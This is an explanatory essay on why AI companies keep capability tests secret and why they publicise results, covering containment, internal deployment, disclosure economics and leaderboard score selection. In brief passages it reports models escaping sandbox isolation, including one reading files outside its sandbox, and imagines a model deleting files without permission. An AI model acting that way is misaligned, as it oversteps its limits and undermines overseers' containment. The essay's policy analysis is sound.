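# Secrecy in AI capability testing and the commercial incentive to publicise performance

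## What companies keep secret when testing AI models, and what they announce

Companies that build advanced AI models test each one before releasing it to the public. They run many of the tests on isolated machines, let few people take part, and keep much of what they learn secret. They also use the same test results to publicise what their models can do, because scores, demonstrations and discoveries bring in customers, investors, staff and political influence. A model is the trained program behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model.

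### From training to launch

A hypothetical company spends months training a model called Heron. During training, its engineers save copies of the unfinished model, known as snapshots. They also keep a version for customers that declines some requests, such as help with building a weapon, and a "helpful-only" version that lacks those safeguards and tries to do whatever the user asks.

Testing starts on the snapshots, well before Heron is finished. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things, such as whether Heron could carry out a computer attack. Whether it would start one unasked is a question of behaviour and needs different tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical capability evaluation, in which the model did two long virology tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen. It scored 0.81 and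 0.87, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Companies often tie such results to capability thresholds, the points at which an ability would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluation group METR, lists these thresholds among the parts shared by twelve company policies.

A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers failed to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. Testers read the logs, fix runs that failed for trivial reasons such as a broken tool, give the model search tools and more time to reason, and try again. Refusals are a common reason for a misleadingly low score. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores on several of its biology tests, so it took some of the published scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The tested model is therefore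 often more dangerous than the product customers get.

Containment means placing technical limits on a model under test: isolated machines, restricted network access, limited permissions and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's precautions into three stages. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, tests alignment and watches behaviour closely once staff start using them, and guards against misuse after release. OpenAI admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models running with reduced safeguards, so that testers could see the full cyber risk, got past the controls meant to isolate them.

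Suppose Heron does well and the company starts using it, perhaps before anyone outside has heard of it, to write code and produce training data for its successor. This is internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is ever released. Apollo Research (2025), another evaluation group, limited the term to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses much the same wording. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, evaluations and upkeep of its core systems, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition seems better, because under Apollo's, Heron would stop being internally deployed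 on launch day even though it would keep doing the same work with the same access to the company's systems.

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies usually use a model internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting staff use an early version widely from 24 February 2026. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure.

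Around this time, the company gives a few outside specialist groups, and perhaps a government institute, access to Heron, though it still does most of the testing itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The outsiders usually use the model through the company's own servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that under this arrangement the company could in principle watch everything the evaluators do, and that it could give them one version of the model and sell another. In November 2026, OpenAI began a closer arrangement, with assessments by four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocols include a secure on-site environment and set periods for publication and disclosure.

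A system card is a company's published report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. A risk report is its published argument about how much danger its models pose, including in internal use. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report covering all its models on a separate schedule. Because system cards are tied to releases, a model with no release date may never get one. Charnock and colleagues add that a card written for a launch can leave out internal work unrelated to the launched product. They would prefer a regular report at least every 90 days.

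The final stage is the launch, which comes with a capability announcement, meaning any public statement, score, demonstration or discovery offered as evidence of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, credits the model with solving two open problems in black hole physics during prerelease testing, and a few lines later gives the price, $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Such announcements can involve selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable results while leaving out others that would change how people read them. If Heron's makers ran twelve tests and published only the nine it won, the announcement could mislead readers about its overall performance even if every number were accurate.

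An unreleased model is one that exists, and may be in use inside a company, but is not available to the public. A withheld model is an unreleased model that the company has announced and says it is holding back for safety reasons. Most unreleased models are instead unfinished, too expensive to run, or scheduled for later release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies doubted whether some of their internal models could ever be released safely.

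### Who knows what

Calling Heron "secret" during these months is vague, because the company may be hiding the model's existence, its scores, the content of the tests, the methods behind its performance, or incidents during testing. It may also share any of these with some people and not others. The table gives an invented example of how this might look a month before launch, and real companies will differ.

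| | The public | Customers | Investors | Outside evaluators | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **That the model exists** | Secret | Known to a few early testers | Known in confidence | Known | Known |
| **Its scores** | Secret | Secret | A few good ones | Those from their own tests | A summary |
| **The content of the tests** | Secret | Secret | Secret | Their own tests only | Their own tests only |
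| **The methods behind its performance** | Secret | Secret | Secret | Mostly secret | Mostly secret |
| **Incidents during testing** | Secret | Secret | Secret | Those they saw themselves | Serious ones, where the law requires a report |

A model's existence is the easiest of these secrets to overlook, because people do not ask about a model they do not know about. Internal models do not generate the user complaints, independent research and press coverage that products on sale do, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably work out on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do. A company can reveal that a model exists and still keep nearly all the other secrets about it. For example, Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model better than its best public one, that the news came from a risk report,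 and that readers could not try the model.

Evaluators keep secrets during testing, as companies do. A private test set is a set of questions kept secret so that models cannot be trained on them, and often it is the evaluator who keeps it secret from the company. Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem that arises when the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. The owner of Heron, for instance, wants assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, but the obvious way to get it is to watch them work, which exposes their questions. When the maintainers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3, they compromised by using a "semi-private" set of questions and keeping the fully private set away from the company's servers.

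Companies are least willing to disclose their methods, which include the model's architecture, the training recipe, the data, and how the model uses computing power on each answer. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers frequently leave architecture out of their technical reports and cite competition as the reason. Disclosure of incidents varies more. Anthropic reported in its system card that, while an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low in severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. Outsiders can't tell from such a report how many other incidents a company left out.

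Giving different amounts of detail to the public, vetted outsiders and governments is called tiered disclosure. The amounts differ because these audiences want different things and can promise different things in return. An evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement and a government can sometimes compel an answer, but the public can do neither. Charnock and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure for internal models, with a general summary for everyone and fuller accounts for trusted evaluators and regulators. They would let companies remove information from the public version for safety, security or commercial reasons. Some of their tiers differ in timing. For example, a company could tell auditors immediately which family a new model belongs to and tell everyone else a little later. They openly acknowledge the weak point of this approach, which is that readers without access to the model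 or the systems around it have few ways to check any of these accounts.

On launch day, the company makes public everything in the top row of the table and part of the second row, but it reveals little more about its methods.

### Secrecy, containment and restricted access

Heron's story involves secrecy, containment and restricted access. People often confuse the three because a model under test tends to be subject to all of them. Secrecy limits information about the model, containment limits what the model can do, and restricted access limits who can use it. The form of restricted access in Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* that is closest to Heron's situation allows only internal staff and a few outside testers to use a model.

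Secrecy, containment and restricted access can each exist without the others. A company may hide every detail of how it trained a chatbot that is neither contained nor restricted, since it can browse the web and anyone can sign up for it. A university group uses containment alone when it downloads a freely available model, runs it on a machine with no network connection, and publishes its questions, logs and results. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.1 but keeps little about it secret. Only vetted individuals and organisations may use the model directly, but it has the same weights as the generally available Fable 5.1, and the company has published a system card of more than 200 pages about it.

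A company that says it tested a model "in a secure environment" has made a claim about containment but has promised nothing about what it will disclose. Secrecy is also a poor substitute for containment or protection against theft. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, hiding a model's existence or capabilities gives some security, since thieves are less likely to go after something they have not heard of. But hiding a model does not stop someone who finds out about it from stealing its weights, or stop the model itself from misbehaving inside the company.

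### Where the two activities conflict

Announcing a model's capabilities is worthwhile only if the audience learns something, but restrictions on testing exist partly to keep certain information from certain audiences. The two conflict when the information that would impress a customer or an investor is also information the restrictions are meant to keep secret.

Companies can often announce a result without revealing what they want to keep secret. If Heron scores well on a public coding benchmark, its makers can publish the score and reveal almost nothing about how they achieved it. The choice is harder if Heron has found a serious flaw in software that half the world's banks use. Publishing the flaw would prove the claim but would also let criminals exploit it. If the company announces only that Heron "finds serious flaws", the banks are protected for now, but readers have to take the company's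 word for it, and competitors and attackers still learn that a model can do this. Briefing the banks and a government agency privately would avoid most of the danger, but the company would also lose most of the publicity.

The same statement can both warn about a model and promote it. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety policy. It explained that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover new flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction. A regulator would read that as a warning, but someone shopping for a security product might well read it as a recommendation.

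## The case for keeping capability tests secret

A company can give four reasons for keeping a capability test secret. Publishing it could help people do harm, push rival companies to move faster, spoil the test for later models, or hurt the company's finances and reputation. These reasons apply to different information. For example, worry about criminals is a reason to hide instructions for an attack, but not a poor score in arithmetic.

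### Helping people do harm

1. Some capability tests produce information that would help a person cause serious harm.
2. If the company publishes that information, people who want to cause harm will learn things they would not otherwise have known.
3. The information will help those people more than it helps the people trying to stop them.
4. So the company should keep the information from the public.

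Most people would agree that some tests produce dangerous information. If Heron writes a workable plan for acquiring a pathogen, the transcript is dangerous, and so are the prompts and tools the testers used to elicit it. The score is far less dangerous because it reveals none of the steps, though an attacker could learn from it that Heron is worth stealing or tricking.

The third premise is more doubtful, because defenders can read the publication too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more. The paper appeared after OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator. Critics of the delay had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find.

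Publication helps attackers only if they would not have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other, and if they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that it makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps experts, who can build the rest themselves, while finished code helps people with little skill, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one. Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it and enough of them then work on a solution, but a solution must also exist and reach everyone who needs it without too great a burden.

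Most of these factors favour disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy offers less protection. In biology, by contrast, research on how to make a new virus helps defenders only if they can turn it into a vaccine or some other protection, and for some viruses they cannot. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine. The balance might still favour publication if scientists could develop an effective treatment in reasonable time.

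In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined the extreme case of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against. The more independent groups that can make it, the more likely it is that someone eventually releases it.

A common objection to keeping capability tests secret is that it is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to take, since otherwise every group could use the same excuse to publish. This reply is persuasive while only a few companies have the knowledge and could all withhold it, but much weaker once one of them has published. Another version of the objection is that the most capable attackers, such as hostile states, can do the research themselves. Perhaps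 they can, but many other attackers can't.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication in AI would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They based this on examples, not measurements. Their favourable view of publication in software security also depended on patches arriving quickly. If a model like Heron finds flaws faster than programmers can fix them, immediate publication could favour attackers in software too, at least until they catch up.

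### Security by obscurity

Many security researchers would be suspicious of this argument because it sounds like "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a good system for military codes should not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how security researchers came to accept this view. They grant that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But hiding is a problem when it is the main protection, because someone else can still find any flaw and the owners may feel safer than they are. When a system is open, more people can look for flaws and other designers can learn what to avoid.

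People who accept Kerckhoffs's principle can still delay publishing some information. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then tells the public. This custom took decades to establish, and some companies still respond to such reports with hostility. Hall and colleagues also relay security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the bugs promptly.

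The comparison holds well for the protections around an AI model. A trick that gets Heron to ignore its safeguards works whether or not anyone has published it, and Heron's makers can start fixing the problem once they know about it. The same is true of a hole in the sandbox. A company that hides how it contains and tests its models gives up the chance to have outsiders spot its mistakes. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage the kind of research that would find them.

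The argument for publishing weaknesses so that they can be fixed fails for knowledge of what a model can do to other people. The owner of a weak code can replace it, but a model's makers cannot replace everything the model might be used to attack. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update will change that. Even ordinary locks can be hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its other keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Publishing was normal in his field, but locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

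Heron's pathogen plan is even less like a software flaw. The plan does not protect anything, so Kerckhoffs's principle gives no reason to publish it. A company could publish the design of its sandbox and keep the transcript secret without contradicting itself.

Systems for detecting misuse are a harder case because attackers can practise against them. Grover's developers built the AI model to write fake news articles, and also built a detector for such articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing them. A detector this easy to get around is weak, as Kerckhoffs would say, but it may be the only one available.

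### Telling rivals what is possible

1. Evidence that a model can do something tells rivals that it is possible and where to invest, even if they learn nothing about the method.
2. Rivals who learn this will move faster.
3. A faster or closer race leaves every company less room for safety work.
4. So a company should keep quiet about new capabilities.

Bostrom defends the third premise by imagining a company that has finished a very powerful model and needs six more months to make it controllable. A company with a long lead can take the six months, but in a close race the delay may give the lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of a model runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

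Bostrom was mainly worried about companies sharing code and scientific ideas, which would narrow the gap between competitors. He thought openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare for advances in AI, but might also worsen the race between developers. On that risk, he cited *Racing to the precipice*, a model of an AI arms race that he had published with Armstrong and Shulman in 2016. In the model, each team can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety, and the danger rises as teams learn more about each other.

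Later theoretical models complicate this result. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Competitors who discover they are far apart have less reason to compete hard, while those who discover they are close may cut corners to win. The second, more dangerous case fairly describes a market in which several companies release similar AI models within weeks of each other.

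Secrecy can also make it harder for companies to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because neither firm can see whether the other is keeping to it.

The objection to disclosure is stronger when the information is a safety warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. If the company warns the people who could defend against it, a rival also learns how far the company has got. When evidence of danger is also strong evidence of a competitive threat, the rival sometimes responds by bringing forward its next research investment. More advanced companies lose most from this,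 so they withhold warnings more often, although they probably have the most to warn about. Paying companies to report produces more warnings, but it also makes each warning more likely to speed up a rival.

Ding finds that adding a narrower, confidential channel can sharply reduce this effect. The result is theoretical, with no data on how real companies respond, but it suggests that fear of a race is a much better reason to tell defenders in private than to tell nobody.

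#### Claude in 2022

Anthropic acted on the racing argument in 2022, when it was a startup of roughly 50 people. It had trained a first version of Claude that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought was far more powerful than anything he had seen. Releasing it could have made the company rich and famous, but Anthropic kept it for internal safety testing. Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, according to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*.

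About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a similar product, and the hype and investment that followed started a race anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that month, explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Amodei told Perrigo he suspected the delay was right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut". In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, he said "probably the world gained a few months". He also called the decision "very commercially expensive", because Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

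The expense makes the stated motive easier to believe, since a company interested only in money would have had good reason to release its model. It is much harder to say whether the delay helped, because the estimate of a few months comes from Amodei, who made the decision, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had gone first. Amodei also said that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful these models were, in which case Anthropic's silence did not hide that from them. ChatGPT added proof that the public wanted such a product, which may have mattered more to investors than any test score.

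News of Claude may also have leaked. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The guess points to a weakness in the second premise, because rivals share staff, investors and gossip, and so are often the first outsiders to learn a company's secrets. Another commenter replied that a leak to competitors still speeds up AI less than a public demonstration does, and that a public release speeds it up most. On that view, the delay could have slowed AI development even if OpenAI knew about Claude.

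### Keeping the questions out of training data

1. A test measures a model's ability only if the model has not already learned the answers.
2. Companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so published questions and answers are likely to end up in the training data.
3. A model that has learned the answers will score too high, and the testers may not notice.
4. So testers should keep their questions and answers secret.

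Unlike the first two arguments, this one applies equally to harmless and dangerous tests. A leak can make either a history quiz or a hacking test useless, but the consequences are worse for the hacking test. If Heron scores highly on a leaked hacking test, its makers might add costly safeguards against an ability it lacks, or they might assume it memorised the answers and ignore a real ability.

A company could try to remove test questions from its training data instead of keeping them secret. That works for exact copies but less well for translations, paraphrases and forum posts about the answers.

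The more serious objection is that secrecy protects bad questions along with good ones. If the official answer is wrong, or a question has two reasonable answers, outsiders cannot point it out. Testers could get round this by applying Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography. In a modern code, the design is public and only the key is secret, and the owner can change the key if someone steals it. Testers can treat their questions as the key. They can publish how they write and score the questions, release retired ones, and let a few outside reviewers check the current ones in confidence. If the questions leak, the testers can write new ones, although that is expensive when a virologist has to write each one.

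The argument supports keeping a test's questions secret, but not its scores or the fact that it took place. A company that writes its own tests can hide them from the public and still train its model towards them, deliberately or by accident. So the argument supports outside evaluators hiding their questions from the company at least as much as it supports companies hiding theirs from everyone else.

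### Protecting the business

1. Companies spend heavily on finding out what their models can do and how to get the best out of them.
2. Rivals can copy what a company publishes, and they can use unfavourable results against it.
3. Companies will do less of this work if rivals get the benefit for free or if honesty loses them customers.
4. So a company may keep its methods and some of its results secret.

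The third premise follows an old argument in economics, which Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter, that a firm has less reason to produce ideas if it cannot profit from them. But a firm can often profit from an idea it has made public, because copying takes time, which gives the firm a head start, and because the idea may raise the value of something else it sells. Openness also helps with hiring, because researchers like to publish and build a reputation. Bostrom could not say whether a general rule in favour of openness would speed up or slow progress. People who accept the racing argument might not mind slower progress.

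Secrecy is harder to defend when it protects a reputation than when it protects a method. The company that makes Heron may reasonably hide an expensive technique for improving its scores. But if Heron deleted files without permission during testing, its customers have a strong interest in knowing, and avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason for the company not to tell them.

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure can mislead customers when only one company discloses. If Heron's makers report ten incidents and a rival reports none, customers may decide that Heron is the more dangerous model, when its makers may only have looked harder. Requiring every company to report its incidents would solve this problem, while letting every company stay silent would leave customers knowing nothing about incidents at any of them.

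### When commercial secrecy passes for caution

Danger is a more respectable reason for secrecy than profit, so a company that wants secrecy for profit has an incentive to cite danger instead. It may not notice that it is doing so. Bostrom considers the idea that an unusually altruistic group should stay closed to avoid letting in less conscientious outsiders. He adds in a note that most groups will probably think they are unusually altruistic, whether or not they are.

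Companies can just as easily use the racing argument to justify secrecy they want for commercial reasons. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. A company that cared only about its trade secrets would follow the same policy, so the policy is weak evidence that Anthropic's stated reason was true, though it does not show that the reason was false. The delay of Claude is better evidence, because Anthropic had a commercial incentive to release it sooner.

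The confusion could do most damage in private safety research, meaning unpublished work on making models safer. When a company keeps a safety technique to itself, other companies either repeat the work or build their models without it. Bostrom thought openness about such techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it did not give away too much else.

Some evidence suggests that commercial concerns affect what companies publish. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals, including on safety. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished. The lack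 of publication alone proves little about motives, since writing up research takes time and many results are too minor to justify the effort.

Some safety research also makes models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic counts it as safety research but acknowledges a long debate over whether it "really" was, given how much economic value it produces. A company that kept such a technique private could truthfully say that publishing it would speed up its rivals, but it would also be protecting its profits.

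One way to separate the motives is to ask whether Heron's makers would still withhold an item if someone fully compensated them for any lost sales, lost lead or embarrassment. The table gives plausible answers for some of the things they might want to hide.

| Item | Would they still withhold it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the pathogen plan | Yes | It could help someone do harm |
| Questions in a current test | Yes, until they retire the test | Later models could learn the answers |
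| Technique for improving Heron's coding | Perhaps | It could speed up rivals |
| Technique for making models refuse dangerous requests | Probably not | Other companies could use it, unless it also shows how to defeat the refusals |
| Escape from the sandbox, now repaired | No | Other companies could check for the same hole |
| Poor score on a public benchmark | No | Only Heron's reputation suffers |

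The test is least useful in cases like the coding technique. Even if the company were compensated for its loss, sharing the technique would still help rivals move faster, so a company that sincerely believed the racing argument would keep withholding it, and an insincere one could claim the same reason.

The company is also answering a hypothetical question about itself, so outsiders need to look at what it does. They can see whether it shares the withheld information in confidence with people who could use it for defence. Each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak, but a company worried about criminals has little reason to refuse every vetted evaluator and government agency. They can also see whether it publishes the same kind of information when the news is good. If Heron's makers call its biology scores too dangerous to release one year and put them in the launch announcement the next,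 danger was probably not why they withheld them.

Decisions about secrecy work best when the company considers each part of a test report separately. A twenty-page report might contain one paragraph that would help someone make a weapon and several pages that would only embarrass the company. The danger in that paragraph justifies redacting it, but not withholding the whole report.

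## Why companies publicise performance, and how selectively

A company that keeps a test result secret gives up any benefit from announcing it. A good result can bring in customers, who find it hard to judge a model before they buy. A bank choosing between two models can try both for a week, but a week won't show which makes fewer mistakes over a year, so the bank also looks at published scores. A good result also helps with hiring, because researchers like to work with the strongest models. Politicians are more likely to consult a company if they think its models are ahead.

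Announcements also help companies raise money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees, and all but about $2 billion went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). Seven other firms, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately. The price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, 2026). In a video for prospective investors, Dario Amodei said that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if done right, and that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully.

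Nobody can say how much of this money Anthropic raised because of its capability announcements, since investors were also buying into a business with existing customers. But a valuation of $1.5 trillion depends heavily on what future models will do, and outsiders have little evidence about that besides how the latest ones perform. Securities law penalises misleading statements to investors but leaves companies much choice about which true results to publicise.

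### Why silence usually looks bad

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, separately explain how customers might see through a company that publishes only good news. Both assume that a seller knows its product's quality and can prove it, that it can stay silent but cannot lie, and that buyers know all this.

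Companies can be driven to disclose the quality of their products by a process economists call unravelling. In a simple example, the quality of AI models ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay what they expect a model to be worth. If every company stayed silent, customers would value each model at the average, 50, so any company with a better model would gain by disclosing its quality. Customers would then know that the silent companies' models were all below 50 and would value them at 25. Companies with models between 25 and 50 would then disclose too, customers would value the rest at 12.5, and so on until only the company with the worst model had nothing to gain.

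Boyan Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, added a cost of disclosing. For an AI company, the cost might be the price of a credible test, or the advantage that rivals get from reading the results. Call the cost *c*, and let *t* be the quality at which a company doesn't mind whether it discloses or stays silent. The silent companies then lie between 0 and *t*, so customers value them at *t*/2. A company at exactly *t* would get *t* − *c* by disclosing. Since the two amounts must be equal,

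*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 10, companies whose models are worth more than 20 disclose, and customers value the models of silent companies at 10. A company whose model is worth exactly 20 gets 10 either way, because disclosing would earn it 20 minus the cost of 10. If disclosure costs 50 or more, no company discloses. Under these assumptions, silence is easy to interpret because a silent company always has a worse model than any company that discloses.

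### When publishing is dangerous

A company's silence is harder to interpret if disclosure does more harm when its model is more capable. Evidence that a model can do something dangerous might help criminals or speed up rivals, and a weak model produces no such evidence. Suppose the harm from disclosure is 10 for models with a capability of up to 80 and 100 for stronger ones, so that the strongest fifth of companies never disclose.

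The silent companies are now those with quality from 0 to *t* and from 80 to 100. Their average quality is (*t*²/2 + 1,800)/(*t* + 20), where 1,800 is the strong group's range of 20 multiplied by its average quality of 90. A company at *t* is again indifferent when this average equals *t* − 10. That simplifies to *t*² + 20*t* − 4,000 = 0, so *t* is about 54.

The threshold has risen from 20 to 54, and customers value a silent company at about 44. This is far too low for the strong group and too high for the weak group, whose average is 27. A company with a model worth 50 would have disclosed when silence implied a weak model, but it now does better by keeping quiet, because customers can't rule out that its model is extraordinary. The sudden jump in cost is artificial, but a gradual rise has a similar effect if the cost eventually grows fast enough to outweigh the benefit of disclosing a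 better model.

The strongest companies lose the most when silence is mistaken for weakness, so they have a reason to explain why they are silent. A warning that their results are dangerous can also serve as publicity. But they can withhold only the dangerous results and publish the rest, so danger is a poor explanation for publishing nothing.

The assumptions behind unravelling also fail in real markets. Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that silence is less suspicious when buyers aren't sure the seller has anything to disclose. Customers often don't know which tests an AI company has run. Buyers may also be too trusting. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), recipients were not sceptical enough of senders who withheld information. Finally, an AI company can choose among hundreds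 of results from many versions of a model, rather than having a single quality score to reveal or hide.

### Choosing the best of 27

This choice matters a great deal on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

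The leaderboard's operators let companies test unreleased variants of a model under false names and see the scores privately. A company could test many variants, publish the score of its favourite and never mention the others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for these variants in a sample of contests from January to March 2025. They attributed 27 to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Including the separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

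Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result because the highest score probably belongs to a variant that benefited from measurement error. Suppose Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, and their scores had independent errors that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The error in any single score would average zero, but the highest of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. The expected excess would be about 6 points with two variants and about 15 with ten, so much of the inflation comes from the first few extra tries.

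The excess is smaller if the variants' errors are correlated. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong on a fixed exam, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If all 27 variants share half the variance of their errors, the excess falls from 20 points to about 14. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead must be to be statistically significant after hidden testing. Depending on how similar the variants were, 27 of them required the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

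Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, where scores come from fixed questions. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even before allowing for hidden variants. Many claims to be one place ahead of a competitor would therefore mean little even if every company tested only once.

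#### The dispute over the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulation but reported it inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives the same expected gain for 50 equally good variants with a measurement error of about 5 points.

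The real experiments are more informative than the simulation. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. This doesn't refute the criticism, because a company allowed to publish the higher of two scores can benefit from the noise. A gain of 11 or 17 points barely changes how often a model wins, but on a crowded leaderboard it can move the model up several places in the ranking that companies advertise.

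LMArena argues more convincingly that the inflation fades as users vote on the released model, because luck in the earlier votes does not carry over. If there are as many new votes as old ones and the score counts both equally, an excess of 20 points falls to 10. This helps people who check the leaderboard months later more than those who read the launch announcement, which appears when the score is most likely to be inflated.

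LMArena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, and that this is good for everyone. Variants often differ in score. For example, two versions of a larger Aya model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Choosing the better one is a real improvement, provided that voters reward the qualities customers need and the company releases the version it tested. Meta did not meet the second condition when it launched Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised its entry to appeal to human voters. They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

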